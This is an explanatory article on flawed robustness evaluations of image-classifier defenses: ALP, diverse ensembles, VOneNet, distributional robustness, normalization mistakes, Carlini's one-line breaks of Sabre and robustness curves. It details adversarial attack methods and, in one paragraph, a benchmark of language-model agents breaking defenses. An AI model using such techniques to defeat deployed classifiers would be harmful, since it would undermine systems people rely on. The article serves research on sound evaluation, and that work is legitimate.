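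Qin and colleagues suspected that 16/255 was too large a budget. In the images their attack produced, they could see parts of objects from other classes laid over the original picture, so some of the untargeted errors at that budget may be reasonable classifications of the altered picture. But the size of the budget does not explain the ALP network's poor results, because the networks of Xie and colleagues withstood far more of the targeted attacks at the same budget.

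### What became of the claim

Later researchers stopped treating 27.9% as a reliable measure of ALP's robustness. Xie and colleagues cited it as the previous best result but called the claimed robustness "subject to controversy". Brendel and colleagues listed it beside the 0.6% from what they considered the best outside evaluation.

Xie and colleagues also undermined the case that defenses on ImageNet needed ALP. Kannan and colleagues had found adversarial training weak at that scale and presented pairing as a large improvement on it. Xie and colleagues made ordinary adversarial training work with 30 attack steps per training image and 128 graphics processors. Their larger network, without any denoising, kept 52.5% accuracy under 10-step attacks and 39.2% under 2,000-step attacks.

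Pairing may still add a little robustness on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) reports 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for ALP and 34.5% for adversarial training alone, although ALP's clean accuracy was about four points lower. Mosbach and colleagues had also found a gain on CIFAR-10, from 7.3% to 10.7%, but at a budget of 16/255, where both scores are close to random guessing and are weak evidence about robustness.

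ALP also helped against image changes that no attacker had designed, a benefit Kannan and colleagues had not claimed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that a public ALP network had a 41% drop in a measure of how often its label flipped under slight noise, blur and simulated weather.

Goodfellow and Kurakin, two of ALP's three inventors, and Athalye, one of its attackers, co-wrote the 2019 guide to testing defenses with Carlini and others. They list the attack on ALP among the papers that exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations. They advise defenders to check that doubling the number of attack steps does not increase the success rate, and to state whether attacks are targeted. They also ask defenders to release the exact network they evaluated, since results on a different one may not match the paper's.

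## Three defenses whose robustness was reported at small budgets

The ALP paper claimed robustness at an unusually large budget. Other papers reported results at unusually small ones, such as 0.008 for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. A small budget does not make a claim false, and its significance varies from case to case. One ensemble of networks failed even at the small budget its inventors had chosen. A network modeled on the visual cortex resisted tiny changes but not changes of the customary size. A third method had a mathematical guarantee that covers only small changes, a limit its inventors stated openly.

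### An ensemble trained to disagree

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. This gives little protection when an image that fools one network often fools the others. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore trained three networks together to give different probabilities to the wrong labels. All three should label a photograph of a dog "dog", but if one ranks "cat" second, the others should rank different labels second, so that pushing the picture toward "cat" brings only one network closer to a mistake.

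Pang and colleagues measured the disagreement by scaling each network's list of wrong-label probabilities to length 1. The ensemble's diversity is the squared volume that the scaled lists span, which runs from 0 to 1. For two networks, this is 1 minus the square of the lists' dot product. Suppose one network puts all its wrong-label probability on "cat", and the other splits its wrong-label probability between "cat" and "ship" in the ratio 3 to 4. The scaled lists are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, and the diversity is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

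The training also rewarded entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the ensemble's average prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that without this reward, the best solution gives the right label a probability of 1, so the networks' predictions can't differ.

These are their results on CIFAR-10 for the two best-known iterative attacks:

| Attack | Budget | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy reward only | Entropy and diversity |
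|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| BIM | 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

Most of the gain came from the entropy reward, and rewarding diversity as well added only about three to five points. The budgets are about one third and two thirds of the customary 8/255. The iterative attacks ran at 0.005 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and at 0.1 and 0.15 on MNIST, at most half the usual 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the single-step FGSM attack ran at 0.02 and 0.04. PGD also ran at 0.05 on CIFAR-10, in a separate test of whether images made to fool one network in the ensemble would fool the others.

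The abstract reports improved robustness without stating a budget, but the tables give one for every L∞ result. Pang and colleagues wrote that with larger perturbations "neither existing defenses nor our method" could avoid mistakes, and they suggested using the ensemble's diversity to detect such images instead. If "larger" included 8/255, this was too pessimistic about existing defenses, because adversarial training had kept 47% accuracy at that budget in the 2018 tests by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

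### The break at 0.01

The ensemble's robustness turned out to be illusory even at the smaller budget. Tramèr and colleagues started from the inventors' own evaluation code and trained weights, and strengthened the attack in stages without ever raising the limit of 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy at 0.01 |
|---|---|
| PGD as the inventors ran it, 10 steps of 0.001 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
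| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding the attack of Brendel and colleagues | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Brendel and colleagues' attack started from images altered by as much as 0.15, far outside the budget, but its final images were altered by no more than 0.01.

Two oddities in the published results had made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. One was that BIM often did better than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start, and PGD's random start normally helps an attacker. The step size probably explains this. Ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.01. BIM starts from the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the budget in either direction. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that starts 0.008 below its original value can get no higher than 0.002 above it.

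The other oddity was that the diverse ensemble scored 30.4% at 0.02 while an adversarially trained one scored 27.8%. The first figure comes from PGD and the second from BIM, but each is that ensemble's lowest score against any of the iterative L∞ attacks at 0.02, so they are the right ones to compare. Under PGD alone, the adversarially trained ensemble was ahead, with 32.8%.

Pang and colleagues had seen accuracy fall almost to zero under much larger perturbations, which is a routine check on an attack. A weak attack can also pass this check, because even ten poorly chosen steps will fool a network if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough. Since the ensemble's accuracy is zero at 0.01, it must also be zero at the larger budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, lists networks from 2020 that keep about 60% accuracy at 8/255.

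### A model of the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared how well 30 image classifiers predicted recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaques. The classifiers that predicted best also tended to withstand attacks best, so the researchers built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1.

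The model has 512 filters that respond to stripes of various widths and orientations, with settings drawn from measurements of real neurons. It adds random noise to each filter's output, and the noise grows with the output, as it does in a living brain. The rest of the network learns from ordinary ImageNet photographs, without adversarial examples.

Dapello and colleagues tested VOneNets with PGD at L∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, and L1 budgets of 40 and 160. The smaller L∞ budget is a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image. They gave all of these budgets in the main text and in a figure caption, but in the abstract they described the perturbations only as "imperceptibly small."

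A ResNet-50 with the V1 front end kept 61.9% accuracy at a budget of 1/1020 and 30.3% at 1/255, where an ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 1%. The supplementary curves extend to 4/255, where the accuracy of the network with the front end also fell nearly to chance. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Qin and colleagues tested kept about 39% at 4/255, so the front end is no substitute for adversarial training at that budget.

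### What the headline compared

According to the abstract, VOneNets outperformed ordinary networks by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. Both figures are based on the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on common image corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. One of the existing methods was adversarial training at 4/255, four times the largest L∞ budget in the test. That network had the highest average accuracy under attack, even at these small budgets, but did much worse on the corruptions, so the VOneNets' 3% lead was in overall performance and not in resistance to attack.

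VOneNet was ahead in some of the individual attack tests, particularly in L1. Clean accuracy strongly influences results at tiny budgets, because a network attacked with a nearly zero budget scores close to its clean accuracy, and adversarial training had lowered that considerably. Large budgets instead favor the network trained to resist large changes.

AIwire (2020), a technology news site, reported a "four-fold improvement in resisting adversarial attacks". The figure probably refers to perturbation size, since the V1 front end let a ResNet-50 withstand perturbations roughly four times as large at the same accuracy. But the ordinary network was already close to chance at 1/255, so quadrupling its tolerance only raised the perturbation size at which accuracy neared chance to 4/255. A later survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), also credited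 the design with a "remarkable improvement in adversarial robustness".

### What the reviewers asked

Dapello and colleagues presented VOneNet at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The NeurIPS reviewers (2020) worried about whether the attack was strong enough, but none of the four objected to the size of the budgets. One was "very skeptical" because so many earlier claims of robustness had failed, and asked for larger steps, other attacks and more samples to average out the noise, since the researchers had averaged the gradient over only ten random draws at each step.

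In reply, Dapello and colleagues ran more tests, as they noted in the October 2020 revision of their paper, with up to 128 draws, up to 1,000 steps and several step sizes. With the best step size and 128 draws, accuracy at 1/255 on 500 images fell from about 29% to 26%. They also ran the attack of Brendel and colleagues on a version without noise and got nearly the same scores as with PGD. The skeptical reviewer then supported acceptance, and NeurIPS accepted the paper, with the concerns about the robustness tests recorded in the meta-review.

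These extra tests make the result at 1/255 much more credible than the ensemble's result at 0.01, which collapsed when someone enlarged the steps. They don't show whether 1/255 is a useful budget.

### VOneNet at 8/255

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 front end on a small three-layer network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the customary budget:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
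|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 front end without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack is normally stronger than plain PGD, but it was much weaker against the noisy front end, so the noise had evidently disrupted it. Using the lower score for each network, the V1 front end scored 9.5% and adversarial training 26.2%, at almost the same clean accuracy. Su and Kempe called the front end's robustness slight but genuine, since a network without it had none.

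Su and Kempe attributed the original paper's more favorable results to attacks at "1/16 of the standard magnitude". That ratio is correct if the standard is 4/255, the budget of the adversarially trained network in that paper, and the attack is the weaker of the paper's two L∞ attacks, at 1/1020. If the standard is instead the 8/255 that Su and Kempe used, the original L∞ budgets were 1/32 and 1/8 of it.

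Su and Kempe's experiment is not a direct retest, because the images were much smaller than ImageNet photographs and the network was far simpler than a ResNet-50. They were also promoting their own front end, based on a mathematical transform called wavelet scattering. But their result agrees with the near-chance accuracy of the original network at 4/255. Neither result contradicts the accuracy that Dapello and colleagues reported at 1/255. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) have since introduced a more detailed model of early vision, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, as a way to handle common corruptions.

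### A guarantee that depends on small changes

With VOneNet, the small budget was a choice about testing. For Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), it followed from the mathematics. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, they replaced the attacker's fixed limit with a price. For each training image z₀, their method looks for the altered image z that gives the attacker the largest net gain:

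$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\left\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\right\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss of a network with weights θ, c is the squared L2 size of the change, and γ is the penalty per unit of c. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of φ. When γ is high, the penalty for a large change exceeds the loss it adds, so a high γ corresponds to a small budget.

The penalty on squared distance also determines whether the search for the worst change is reliable. Suppose that moving an image a distance t in some direction raises the loss by 2t + 3t². With a penalty of 8, the attacker's net gain is 2t − 5t², which has a single peak at t = 0.2. With a penalty of 5, it is 2t − 2t², which peaks at t = 0.5. With a penalty of 3 or less, the net gain keeps rising with distance. A real network's loss curves differently in different places, so a low penalty may leave many peaks,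 and a search that climbs the nearest one can miss the worst change. A high enough penalty leaves only one peak, and simple gradient steps are sure to approach it. This requires a network whose loss has no sharp corners, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions instead of the usual ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

Once the search is reliable, it gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do to a set of images:

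$$\text{worst average loss} \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \text{average of } \phi_\gamma$$

In this formula, ρ limits the average squared L2 change across the images, so the attacker may alter some images a lot and others not at all. Setting ρ = ε² covers the usual L2 attack, which changes every image by at most ε. The guarantee limits the average loss, not the number of mistakes. Extending it from the training images to new ones adds an error term, which Sinha and colleagues conceded might be too large for security-critical uses.

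On MNIST, they set γ to about 0.37, and the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger changes, it failed for more than 10% of the images.

### How openly they stated the limit

Sinha and colleagues claimed only "some" robustness in their title, and in the abstract they claimed "moderate levels of robustness" and good results "for imperceptible perturbations". They italicized "small to moderate" in the introduction. In both the experiments and the discussion, they wrote that their method becomes a heuristic like any other when budgets are large.

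They also published unfavorable comparisons in an appendix, where they trained networks for larger changes and compared their method with adversarial training in L∞. Their method did better against imperceptible attacks and on clean images, but worse against attacks with large budgets, especially in L∞. Part of that gap exists because they had trained their own network against L2 changes and the comparison networks against L∞ changes.

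Their L2 curves can't be compared directly with those in other papers because they divided each L2 budget by 9.21, the average L2 length of an MNIST image, before plotting it. The usual L2 budget of 1.5 therefore appears at about 0.16. The L∞ budgets are unchanged because their divisor is 1.00. They stated the scaling in the main text and gave the two divisors in a footnote and a caption, but a reader who missed this would think the L2 budgets were about a ninth of their true size.

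Sinha and colleagues doubted that attacks with large L∞ budgets were worth defending against. They argued that such attacks can make an image unreadable to people, while an L1 attack can concentrate its changes on the part of the image that matters. The first point is sound for MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where an attack can turn the whole image grey, but it is weaker at 0.3.

### How normalization can shrink a budget

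Sinha and colleagues changed the scale deliberately and told their readers, but a similar change can shrink a budget without researchers noticing. In most networks, a step called normalization first takes the pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, subtracts the dataset's average value, and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary.

If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, normalization turns a pixel of 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.4. An attack that caps each change to the normalized values at 8/255, or 0.031, can raise this value to 0.431. Converted back, that is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.431 = 0.608, so the real pixel has moved by only 0.008, or 2/255. To allow a real change of 8/255, the cap on normalized values has to be 8/255 divided by 0.25, which is 0.125.

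The researchers would then report accuracy at 2/255 as accuracy at 8/255. For the imaginary classifier with ten test images, they would report 70% instead of 30%, even with a perfect attack.

Some routine checks would not catch the mistake, because accuracy still falls as the nominal budget grows, more attack steps still help, and a large enough budget still brings accuracy to zero. Attacking an undefended network is a better check. Risse and colleagues tested a small one that kept only 1% accuracy at 4/255, so if a similar network keeps much more than that at a nominal 8/255, the real budget is probably too small. The surest check is to convert the finished images back to ordinary pixel values and measure the largest change, as the script for the MNIST challenge did with every entry.

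The mismatch was much milder for one defense from 2021, which used a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255, according to a note in the RobustBench ranking. Since 0.031 is about 7.9/255, rounding made the budget roughly 1% smaller, far too little to affect most comparisons.

### The case for small budgets

A test at 8/255 cannot rank networks that all score zero there. Dapello and colleagues faced this problem when they compared classifiers with recordings from V1, because 27 of their 30 networks had no adversarial training and would have shown almost no differences in accuracy at 8/255. They chose 1/1020 because it separated those networks' scores. At the small budgets, the correlation between accuracy under attack and the ability to predict V1 responses was 0.85 across all 30 networks and 0.73 among the 27 alone. At four times those budgets, the overall correlation was 0.82, but most of the differences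 among the 27 had disappeared.

Medical images provide another example. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* describes PGD attacks on a network that identifies subtypes of kidney cancer from tissue images. The researchers scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and about 0.5 for guessing:

| Budget | AUROC |
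|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 |

The largest of these budgets is less than half of 1/255, yet it left the network less accurate than guessing. Tests that began at 8/255 would not have shown any of the decline.

Some guarantees can also be tested fairly only at small budgets. The method of Sinha and colleagues offers proof only when the penalty on perturbations is high, which keeps perturbations small. A test at a larger budget would usefully measure the trained network's performance, but it would not bear on the proof.

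These arguments justify using small budgets to compare networks or check a proof. They give less support to a claim of security, because an attacker can use larger changes. If the original image is stored in 8-bit form, saving the altered version in that form rounds away any change smaller than half a step between pixel values. The L∞ attack at 1/1020 and all three budgets in the pathology study fall below that threshold. Resisting those perturbations therefore gives a network no practical protection against an attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image file.

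## Sabre: high accuracy reported at a budget where it is impossible

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre. Its inventors had plotted high accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can reduce any classifier to guessing. Nicholas Carlini used the plot as evidence that the tests were faulty, then broke several versions of the defense without exceeding its budgets. The inventors responded to each of the early attacks by changing the defense.

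### The cleaning step and the claim

Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed Sabre, a defense that cleans each image before classifying it. Sabre splits the image into components, from broad shapes to fine detail, filters out those likely to carry an adversarial perturbation, and rebuilds the image from the rest. The classifier is adversarially trained, so if the cleaning helps, Sabre should be at least as robust as adversarial training alone.

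Diallo and Patras used the customary budgets, claiming robustness to L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. They also plotted accuracy on MNIST at a range of budgets, with adversarial training and an undefended network for comparison.

### What the plot gave away

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that Sabre's plot shows about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, a figure that GPT-4 estimated from the plot and Carlini checked. The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) gives the figure only as "over 60%". The grey-image argument rules out both figures. Carlini gives the maximum possible accuracy as 10%, but it is strictly 11.35%, the score of a classifier that labels every MNIST image "1".

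No cleaning step can raise that limit, because it receives the same grey picture whichever digit the attacker started from. A randomized defense can't raise it either. It might label the picture "3" in 40% of attempts, but it would do so as often when the original was a seven as when it was a three, so its average accuracy would still be about 10%.

A reader could therefore tell from the plot, without running any code, that something was wrong, but not what. Either a weak attack or an axis in the wrong units would produce such a curve. If the budgets were in normalized units, for instance, 0.5 would correspond to a real change of only about 0.15 with the usual MNIST settings, and high accuracy is possible at that size.

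Another of the paper's results suggested that the attack was flawed. Diallo and Patras reported 83% accuracy in one test without an attack and 94% with one, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. They answered that Sabre had removed noise from the images and so made them easier to classify. Carlini replied that an attack that returned every image unchanged would then have been stronger than theirs. Removing noise may well help a classifier, but Carlini's reply shows that the test was inadequate, because an attack that raises accuracy has not found the worst change within the budget.

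Carlini also described a defense that the same conference had accepted a year earlier. Its paper reported an attack success rate of about 30% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The result would still be wrong if the budget were in normalized units, because 2.5 would then correspond to a real change of about 0.77.

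### One line at a time

The plot was a reason to distrust the tests, but only an attack within the claimed budget could show that the defense itself failed. Carlini began with the inventors' own code and changed very little of it. All of the attacks stayed within 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Version attacked | Change to the attack | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| First public code | Use the real gradient of the cleaning step | 0% |
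| Rounding added | Approximate the gradient of the rounding | Below the baseline |
| Larger revision, May 2024 | Leave out one line of the defense during the attack | 0% |
| Apparently a later version | Reverse the direction of the search | 5% |

The first version was faulty because its test code misused BPDA, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced for steps with no usable gradient. The code applied BPDA to the whole cleaning step, so the attack followed an approximate gradient even though the real one was available and far more useful. When Carlini removed the approximation, accuracy fell to 0%. The test code had caused what Zhang and colleagues call gradient masking, meaning that the gradient does not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples.

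Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete. They published a new version that also rounded the pixel values, a step their paper had not described. They said they had left it out for lack of space and that it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the rounding was unnecessary, the original defense was insecure, and if it was necessary, it belonged in the paper. The objection is persuasive, because the version without rounding had just scored 0%.

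The new code had the opposite fault. The test now computed the gradient of the rounding step directly, although BPDA was designed for steps of this kind. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

The inventors then said the rounding needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, they did not describe the adjustment or supply code for it in the next six weeks, despite six emails and an appeal to the conference's program chairs. Carlini published the first two breaks on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference.

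Diallo and Patras sent revised code in late May. It differed from the previous version by about 300 lines, and the paper again did not include the changes. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy returned to 0%. The final version of Carlini's paper, dated 1 July, adds a fourth break.

Carlini seems to have demonstrated that fourth break in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He did not name the defense but described it as a recent one from the same conference. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 92% on clean images and 100% on a subset of images under the inventors' own attack. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps by changing one character, because they were making the classifier more accurate, and accuracy fell to 5%. In this version at least, the higher accuracy under attack, which Diallo and Patras had explained as noise removal, was a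 sign that the attack was going in the wrong direction.

In the exchange Carlini describes, the disagreement was over which code counted as Sabre, not over the size of the changes, as it was with feature squeezing. Fixing the budget could not settle it, because the defense kept changing and each result applies to only one version of the code. The 0% for the first version does not by itself refute the next. But the published accuracy figures cannot support the later versions either, since those included steps the paper did not describe.

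*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether agents built on language models could break 51 implementations of published defenses, including three versions of Sabre, again at 8/255 or 0.3. The strongest attacks by any agent reduced accuracy to 3.1% on the first version of Sabre and 18.6% on the third. No agent broke the second. *AutoAdvExBench* cautions that these results are not conclusive evidence about any single defense, because some of the implementations were simplified. The agents' failure on the second version is weak evidence that it was robust, since Carlini had already broken it by hand and these early-2025 agents often failed to obtain a gradient through steps such as rounding.

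### A defense set for the expected ε

The added rounding raises a separate problem for any plot of accuracy against the budget. The code chose how coarsely to round from the size of the attack it expected:

$$\text{decimals} = \max\Big(\min\big(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1\big),\; 0\Big)$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, and the max and min keep the result at either 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, the logarithm of 0.375 is about −0.43, which rounds down to −1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 decimals. With ε = 8/255, the logarithm of 0.039 is about −1.41, which rounds down to −2, and the result is 1 decimal. The other cases follow in the same way:

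| Expected ε | Decimals kept | Pixel values after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rounding | Unchanged |
| 8/255 | 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

At 0.3, the rounding works much like the one-bit squeezer in feature squeezing and protects most MNIST pixels in the same way.

The setting for 8/255 gives a photograph much less protection. The cutoffs are only 0.1 apart, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. If the values are spread evenly, an attacker who can move each one by 0.031 in either direction can push about 63% of them across a cutoff. Each value that crosses changes by 0.1 after rounding, more than three times the budget. Rounding can enlarge a perturbation as well as erase it, which may be why Sabre's inventors found that the rounding needed adjusting for CIFAR-10.

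A defender may choose settings with a particular budget in mind. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for a budget of 0.3, but they kept the network fixed when they tested it at other budgets. A deployed classifier also has to use the same settings against every attack, because its owner must choose them before knowing what size of change an attacker will use.

Judging from the code, a plot made by giving Sabre the matching ε at every point would combine results from at least three different classifiers: one without rounding at ε = 0, one that rounds to tenths at budgets below 0.08, and one that rounds to black and white above that. It is uncertain whether Diallo and Patras made their published plot this way, but even the first public version of the code took ε as a setting of the defense.

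Suppose that rounding to tenths gives 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 and 20% at 0.3, while rounding to black and white gives 70% and 60%. A plot that switches between them shows 80% at 0.05 and 60% at 0.3, but neither classifier achieves both. If the first were deployed, an attacker could use a budget of 0.3 and reduce its accuracy to 20%.

Accuracy on such a plot can even rise as the attacker's budget grows. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.07 can raise every black pixel to 0.07, which the defense rounds to 0.1, changing the whole background. At 0.09, the defense switches to rounding every pixel to black or white, and the attacker can change only pixels that began close to 0.5, so accuracy could well be higher than at 0.07. With a fixed classifier, such a rise would suggest a faulty attack, but here the change in rounding would cause it. Drawing a separate curve for each rounding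 setting would avoid this problem.

Re-tuning still cannot explain high accuracy at 0.5. The grey picture limits the accuracy of each classifier individually, including whichever one the defender selects for that budget.

### A weak comparison

Carlini also found the comparison with adversarial training implausible. Diallo and Patras reported that an adversarially trained MNIST network did far worse at 0.3 than earlier researchers had measured. The network that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 still had 88% accuracy at that budget after years of public attacks, so a much lower figure suggests that the comparison network was poorly trained. A weak comparison exaggerates a new defense's improvement, even when both networks are attacked properly.

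Diallo and Patras said they had trained the comparison network with a 7-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Using fewer steps can matter, particularly if each step is small. At the step size of 0.01 used in the original MNIST training, seven steps would move a pixel by at most 0.07, less than a quarter of the budget.

But a small number of steps does not by itself explain poor robustness. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that training with a single attack step can make CIFAR-10 networks about as robust at 8/255 as training with PGD, if the step starts from a random point within the budget. That result is for photographs, so it does not show exactly how a 7-step MNIST network should score, but it suggests that seven well-chosen steps would have been enough for a reasonable comparison.

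A mislabeled axis is also an unlikely explanation for the plot, because adversarial training looks weaker there than in earlier work. If the real budgets had been smaller than labeled, it would have looked stronger. Poor training of the comparison network and a faulty attack on Sabre better explain the two results, and Carlini found the faulty attack in the code.

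## How accuracy across budgets is measured, and why it became standard advice

Carlini suspected Sabre largely because a plot of its accuracy against the budget showed an impossible result at 0.5, which a single figure at 0.3 would not have revealed. Security researchers had drawn such plots since at least 2013. By 2020, several groups were recommending them as the normal way to report robustness, under names such as security evaluation curve, accuracy versus perturbation curve and robustness curve.

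### What the curve records

Let δ*(x) be the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel the image x. For a test set D, Scionis and colleagues define the curve as:

$$\rho^{\star}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^{\star}(x)\|_p > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts at clean accuracy and steps down each time ε reaches the distance of another image. The imaginary classifier with ten test images had distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Its curve starts at 90%, drops to 80% at 1/255 and 70% at 2/255, and reaches zero at 20/255.

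This curve gives all the common single-number summaries. The median distance, 5.5/255, falls where the curve is at 50%. The area under the curve is the mean distance, 6.5/255, because each image adds a tenth of its distance to the area. An image with a distance of 12/255, for example, raises the curve by a tenth up to a budget of 12/255.

Papers differ in what they plot. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) defined the curve using robust error, so theirs rises with ε. Other papers plot the attack's success rate, which is not always 100% minus the accuracy. Dong and colleagues count untargeted successes only among images the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. At 4/255, an attacker can fool the imaginary classifier on three of the nine images it labeled correctly. The success rate is therefore 33%, but the classifier's accuracy is 60% rather than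 67%.

### Two ways to compute it

A researcher using a minimum-norm attack runs it once per image and sorts the distances it returns. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget.

Running a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at every budget would be slow, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each image, and Dong and colleagues used this method. Suppose the smallest successful budget for an image is 6/255 and the search covers budgets up to 16/255. The attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, so the search finds the answer in four runs instead of sixteen.

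This search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. That is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one. If PGD happens to fail at 8/255 on this image, the search moves up to larger budgets and never tries 6/255. Carlini and colleagues also note that an attack generally needs more steps when it is allowed more distortion, yet Dong and colleagues used the same number at every budget, so their curves may be less accurate at large budgets.

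Both methods take a lot of computation for large networks. Risse and colleagues list this as a limitation of their recommendation, since a good curve needs a strong attack on every test image.

### Ceilings from attacks, floors from proofs

An attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify an image, but it can never underestimate it. The measured accuracy curve therefore lies on or above the true one at every perturbation budget ε.

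Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image lowers the measured curve toward the true one. Scionis and colleagues call the result the attack frontier. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise combining attacks image by image instead of reporting the single best attack. If two attacks each fool a different 50 of 100 images, accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 0%, not 50%.

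A proof, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. It gives a certified radius, a distance within which no fooling image exists, but the nearest fooling image may be much farther away. A curve of certified accuracy, the share of images that are correctly classified and certified to at least a given radius, therefore lies on or below the true curve.

Many certified curves come from randomized smoothing, a method developed by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and answers with the most common label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In its simpler form, the L2 radius depends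 only on σ and on the probability p that a noisy copy gets the most common label:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a label predicted 90% of the time gives a radius of 0.32, and one predicted 99% of the time gives a radius of 0.58. Because each image gets its own radius, smoothing produces a curve of accuracy across budgets without extra work.

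Cohen and colleagues observed that their curves decline gradually and then drop abruptly to zero. Sampling alone can cause such a drop. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the most that can be concluded with 99.9% confidence is that p is at least 0.99993. At σ = 0.25, that limits the certified radius to about 0.95. Beyond that radius, the certified curve is at zero whether or not any attack could succeed. Sampling also gives each certificate a small chance of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call the result "approximate" certified accuracy.

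A larger σ extends the curve to larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones, so Cohen and colleagues drew one curve for each σ. Joining the best parts of several curves would have produced a curve that no single classifier achieves, which is also the fault in a plot made by re-tuning Sabre at every budget.

Together, an attack and a proof bound a classifier's robust accuracy. If an attack leaves a classifier with 60% accuracy at some budget and a proof covers 35% of the images, its robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. If one classifier's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack at the same budget and norm, the first is more robust at that budget. Two attack curves cannot establish this, because a stronger attack might lower either one. In practice, the gap between these bounds is often wide. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best defenses without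 proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anyone could prove.

### From spam filters to images

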